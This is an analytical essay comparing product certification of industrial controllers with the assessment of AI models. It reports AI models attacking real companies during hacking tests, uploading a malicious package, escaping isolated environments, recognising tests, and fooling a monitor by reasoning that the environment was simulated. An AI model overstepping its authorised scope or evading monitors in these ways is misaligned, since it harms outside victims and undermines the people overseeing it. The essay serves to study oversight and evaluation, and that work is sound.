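Better instructions help keep an AI model from attacking real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company had the same name and somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. The model recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise covered it, and attacked. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often.

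Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open and makes the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

Certifiers could test a narrow promise instead of a complete specification, for example that an AI agent never submits a form to a public authority without a person's approval. That is probably the best they can do for now. But Achilles was also narrow, and Emerson advertised it as a test of "overall security". A longer list of requirements would have caught most of the basic flaws in controllers, but a list for a general-purpose model would have to grow with every new use.

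### Tests cover only a sample

A controller, like an AI model, accepts far more possible messages than anyone can try. But an engineer can read the controller's login code and see that it checks every message, without sending them all. A model's behaviour comes from a huge number of parameters set by training, and nobody can find a rule by reading them in the same way.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they were consistently right, over repeated tries and all four variants, on an average of 86% of families. Another model managed only 19%.

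The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models probably do better on easy questions in general than on this exam. Even so, a model that gets each step of a job right 97% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

A certifier can run more tests, which is cheaper for a model than for a machine on a test bench. Rare behaviour is still easy to miss. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by writing that the website or program wasn't real. A tester who looked at 1,000 random episodes would have had a 78% chance of seeing none. (The episodes were concentrated in one kind of task, so a tester who suspected that kind would have found them sooner.)

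Running more tests doesn't show how a model behaves in a situation that nobody thinks to test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, its automated assessment rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, as low. The company admitted in September that its pre-release audit had not warned it about misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. When the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

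### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It worries testers because the model could then behave well in tests and badly in use. Ordinary machines can do this too, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, but Volkswagen's engineers had to program the cars to do it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

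Published rates of AI models suspecting a test depend on what researchers count. They can count remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, or examine its internal activity for signs of suspicion that it hasn't written down. By the internal measure, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings. Anthropic called the rates for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". It also found significantly more written remarks about testing in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models cheat at tasks, found very few such remarks.

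*EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives a reason not to compare such rates too closely. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by checking whether a model can tell records of tests from records of real use. The paper found that the choice of AI model used to produce the records of real use accounted for 11% of the variation in the results and could change which models ranked highest.

A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. But when Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model may notice a test without mentioning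 it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make an assessment impossible, even without proof that the awareness changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator could not rely on the results. Declining was better than issuing a certificate based on those results.

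Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real systems as simulated. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it would be in use.

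Assessors with access to a model's internals can reduce the risk that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An assessor who can only send the model questions can't make that adjustment.

### Changes after the test

An Achilles certificate covered one version of a controller, and Brundage and colleagues want conclusions about an AI system to lapse when that system changes. Models need this rule more than controllers do, because their behaviour can differ so much between versions. Anthropic gave eight of its models coding tasks in an isolated environment and counted how often they tried to get out.

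| Model family | Runs with an attempt to get out, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| Opus | 56% (version 4.6), 48% (4.7), 35% (4.8), 15% (5) |
| Sonnet | 70% (version 4.6), 26% (5) |
| Mythos | 59% (version 5), 0% (5.1) |

The rates fall from one model to the next within each family, but Opus 4.8's rate would have been too low an estimate for Mythos 5, and Mythos 5's rate would have been far too high for Mythos 5.1.

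Retraining the same model can matter just as much. Opus 4.8 never carried out a particular simulated attack on another company, but a variant that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. A customer who retrains a model for an ordinary purpose could also change its behaviour without meaning to.

A single product name can also cover two models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered roughly 8% of the tasks in a test of Fable 5 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which included those answers in Fable 5's score. Another company, Vals AI, published two scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are reasonable ways to grade the product, but a buyer needs to know which one a certificate is based on.

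A developer could avoid some of this by keeping a fixed version available for as long as its certificate lasts. But the newer versions in the table mostly behave better, so customers who stayed with the certified one could be worse off, like owners who put off a security patch to keep their Common Criteria certificate.

### Flaws without a complete fix

Engineers know how to fix most of the basic flaws in control equipment, for example by signing the firmware or having the controller check the password itself. These fixes may be expensive, but a tester can then confirm that the flaw is gone. Nobody has a comparable fix for jailbreaks, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Developers can make attacks harder. Mythos 5, for instance, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark that measures how well models resist instructions hidden in the material they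 read. But a model with a good score may still be vulnerable to attacks the benchmark didn't include.

It is also hard to find out why a model misbehaves. After the incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away evidence that it was attacking real systems, and found no single cause. The problem has become less common in newer models, and extra training on respecting limits seems to help. A controller manufacturer in the same position could tell customers that its products now usually refuse unauthorized commands, but it couldn't fully explain why.

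A model that improves on a known test may not improve in other situations. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but its later case studies describe other failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change.

A complete fix protects nobody until someone installs or enables it. Siemens had a proper server-side login for WinCC OA, but some customers didn't switch it on. A partial fix that reaches every user of a model tomorrow may prevent more harm than a complete one that can't be installed until a plant shuts down years later. A certificate could state how long experts needed to break the model's safeguards, without promising that the safeguards are perfect.

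### Harm before release

A certifier normally examines a product before it goes on sale, on the assumption that it can't hurt customers until then. That assumption holds for a controller on a test bench, but an AI agent can do damage during the test.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner. The model then used that company's credentials. In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise. Anthropic had found three incidents by July, and none of the victims had noticed until somebody told them.

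AISI's incident with Mythos 5 also happened in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

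Anthropic disclosed the false police tip in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and others that bypassed restrictions to get data that normally required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police had treated the tip as spam. But some of these actions happened during evaluations and others during Anthropic's internal use, so a certificate issued at release would have come too late.

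Anthropic believes its four hacking incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, ordinary laboratory precautions would prevent much of this harm. The company now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, make sure each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. But testers sometimes need a real internet connection, and developers will want to use new models internally before selling them. An assessor who wants to prevent harm therefore has to examine the developer's own testing and internal use, which product certificates usually ignore.

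### Central updates and monitoring

The manufacturer of a controller can publish a patch, but each owner has to install it, and many plants run old software for decades. No manufacturer could withdraw a PLC from thousands of plants in a day. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can change it for everybody at once, or withdraw it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control order. The order concerned exports, but a dangerous flaw could justify the same step.

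The developer can also watch for misuse. Anthropic checked whether the hacking filters on the public Fable 5 would have stopped three of its incidents, which happened in tests without those filters. The filters flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

This narrows the gap considerably, but only if the monitoring works and someone acts on it. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Monitoring also has to cover the right places. Anthropic had checked only samples of most evaluations, and it didn't find the earliest of the four incidents, from January, until August. With central updating, a bad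 update also reaches everyone as fast as a good one.

None of this applies to a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek can improve the filter on its online service, but it can't repair, watch or recall the copies of R1 on other people's computers. A downloaded model is like an old controller in this respect, but it is worse in that its user can deliberately remove the safeguards. Assessors do have one advantage with a downloaded model, because anyone can test a copy without the developer's permission, and the results stay true of that copy until someone alters it. A certificate for the hosted version of a model should therefore not cover the downloadable one, even if they started out identical.

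### Deep access to a few developers

Forescout had to deal with ten manufacturers and dozens of product families, many with proprietary protocols. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a few agreements could give assessors most of what they need.

Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents is an example. METR gets at least eight weeks, far longer than it had with Mythos 5.1 before release. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to tell it confidential information.

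Someone with that kind of access can rerun a model from any point in a transcript and change one detail, whereas an engineer investigating a plant accident can seldom repeat it so exactly. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and thought its models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It then reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation.

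The weakness is that developers grant this access by choice. METR's agreement came after models had already attacked real companies, and Anthropic could have refused it. Until the law gives assessors a right to deep access, such access will narrow the gap only at companies willing to allow it.

### AI as an aid to evaluators

Lack of expert time was one of the main obstacles to testing controllers properly. Forescout's longest analyses took about six person-months, while an assessor usually has two weeks at most, so AI would have to make the work about 13 times faster to fit it into that time. That seems achievable for models that can already carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, though analysing an unfamiliar controller is a different task.

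AI has already made it much faster to review large sets of records. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. At five minutes per transcript, that review would take one person about 380 working years. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

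Evaluators still can't trust the result without checking it. Anthropic's first search, which also used AI, missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. A model that reviews another model may share its blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning shows how this could happen. People make mistakes at the next stage too. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

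If a model can work out a controller's proprietary protocol in two weeks, a certifier can finally test it, but an attacker can use the same knowledge to stop the controller. With a new product or a hosted AI model, the certifier can look first and the developer can make changes before attackers reach it. But controllers already in plants may take years to replace, and faster reverse engineering will make them easier to attack in the meantime.
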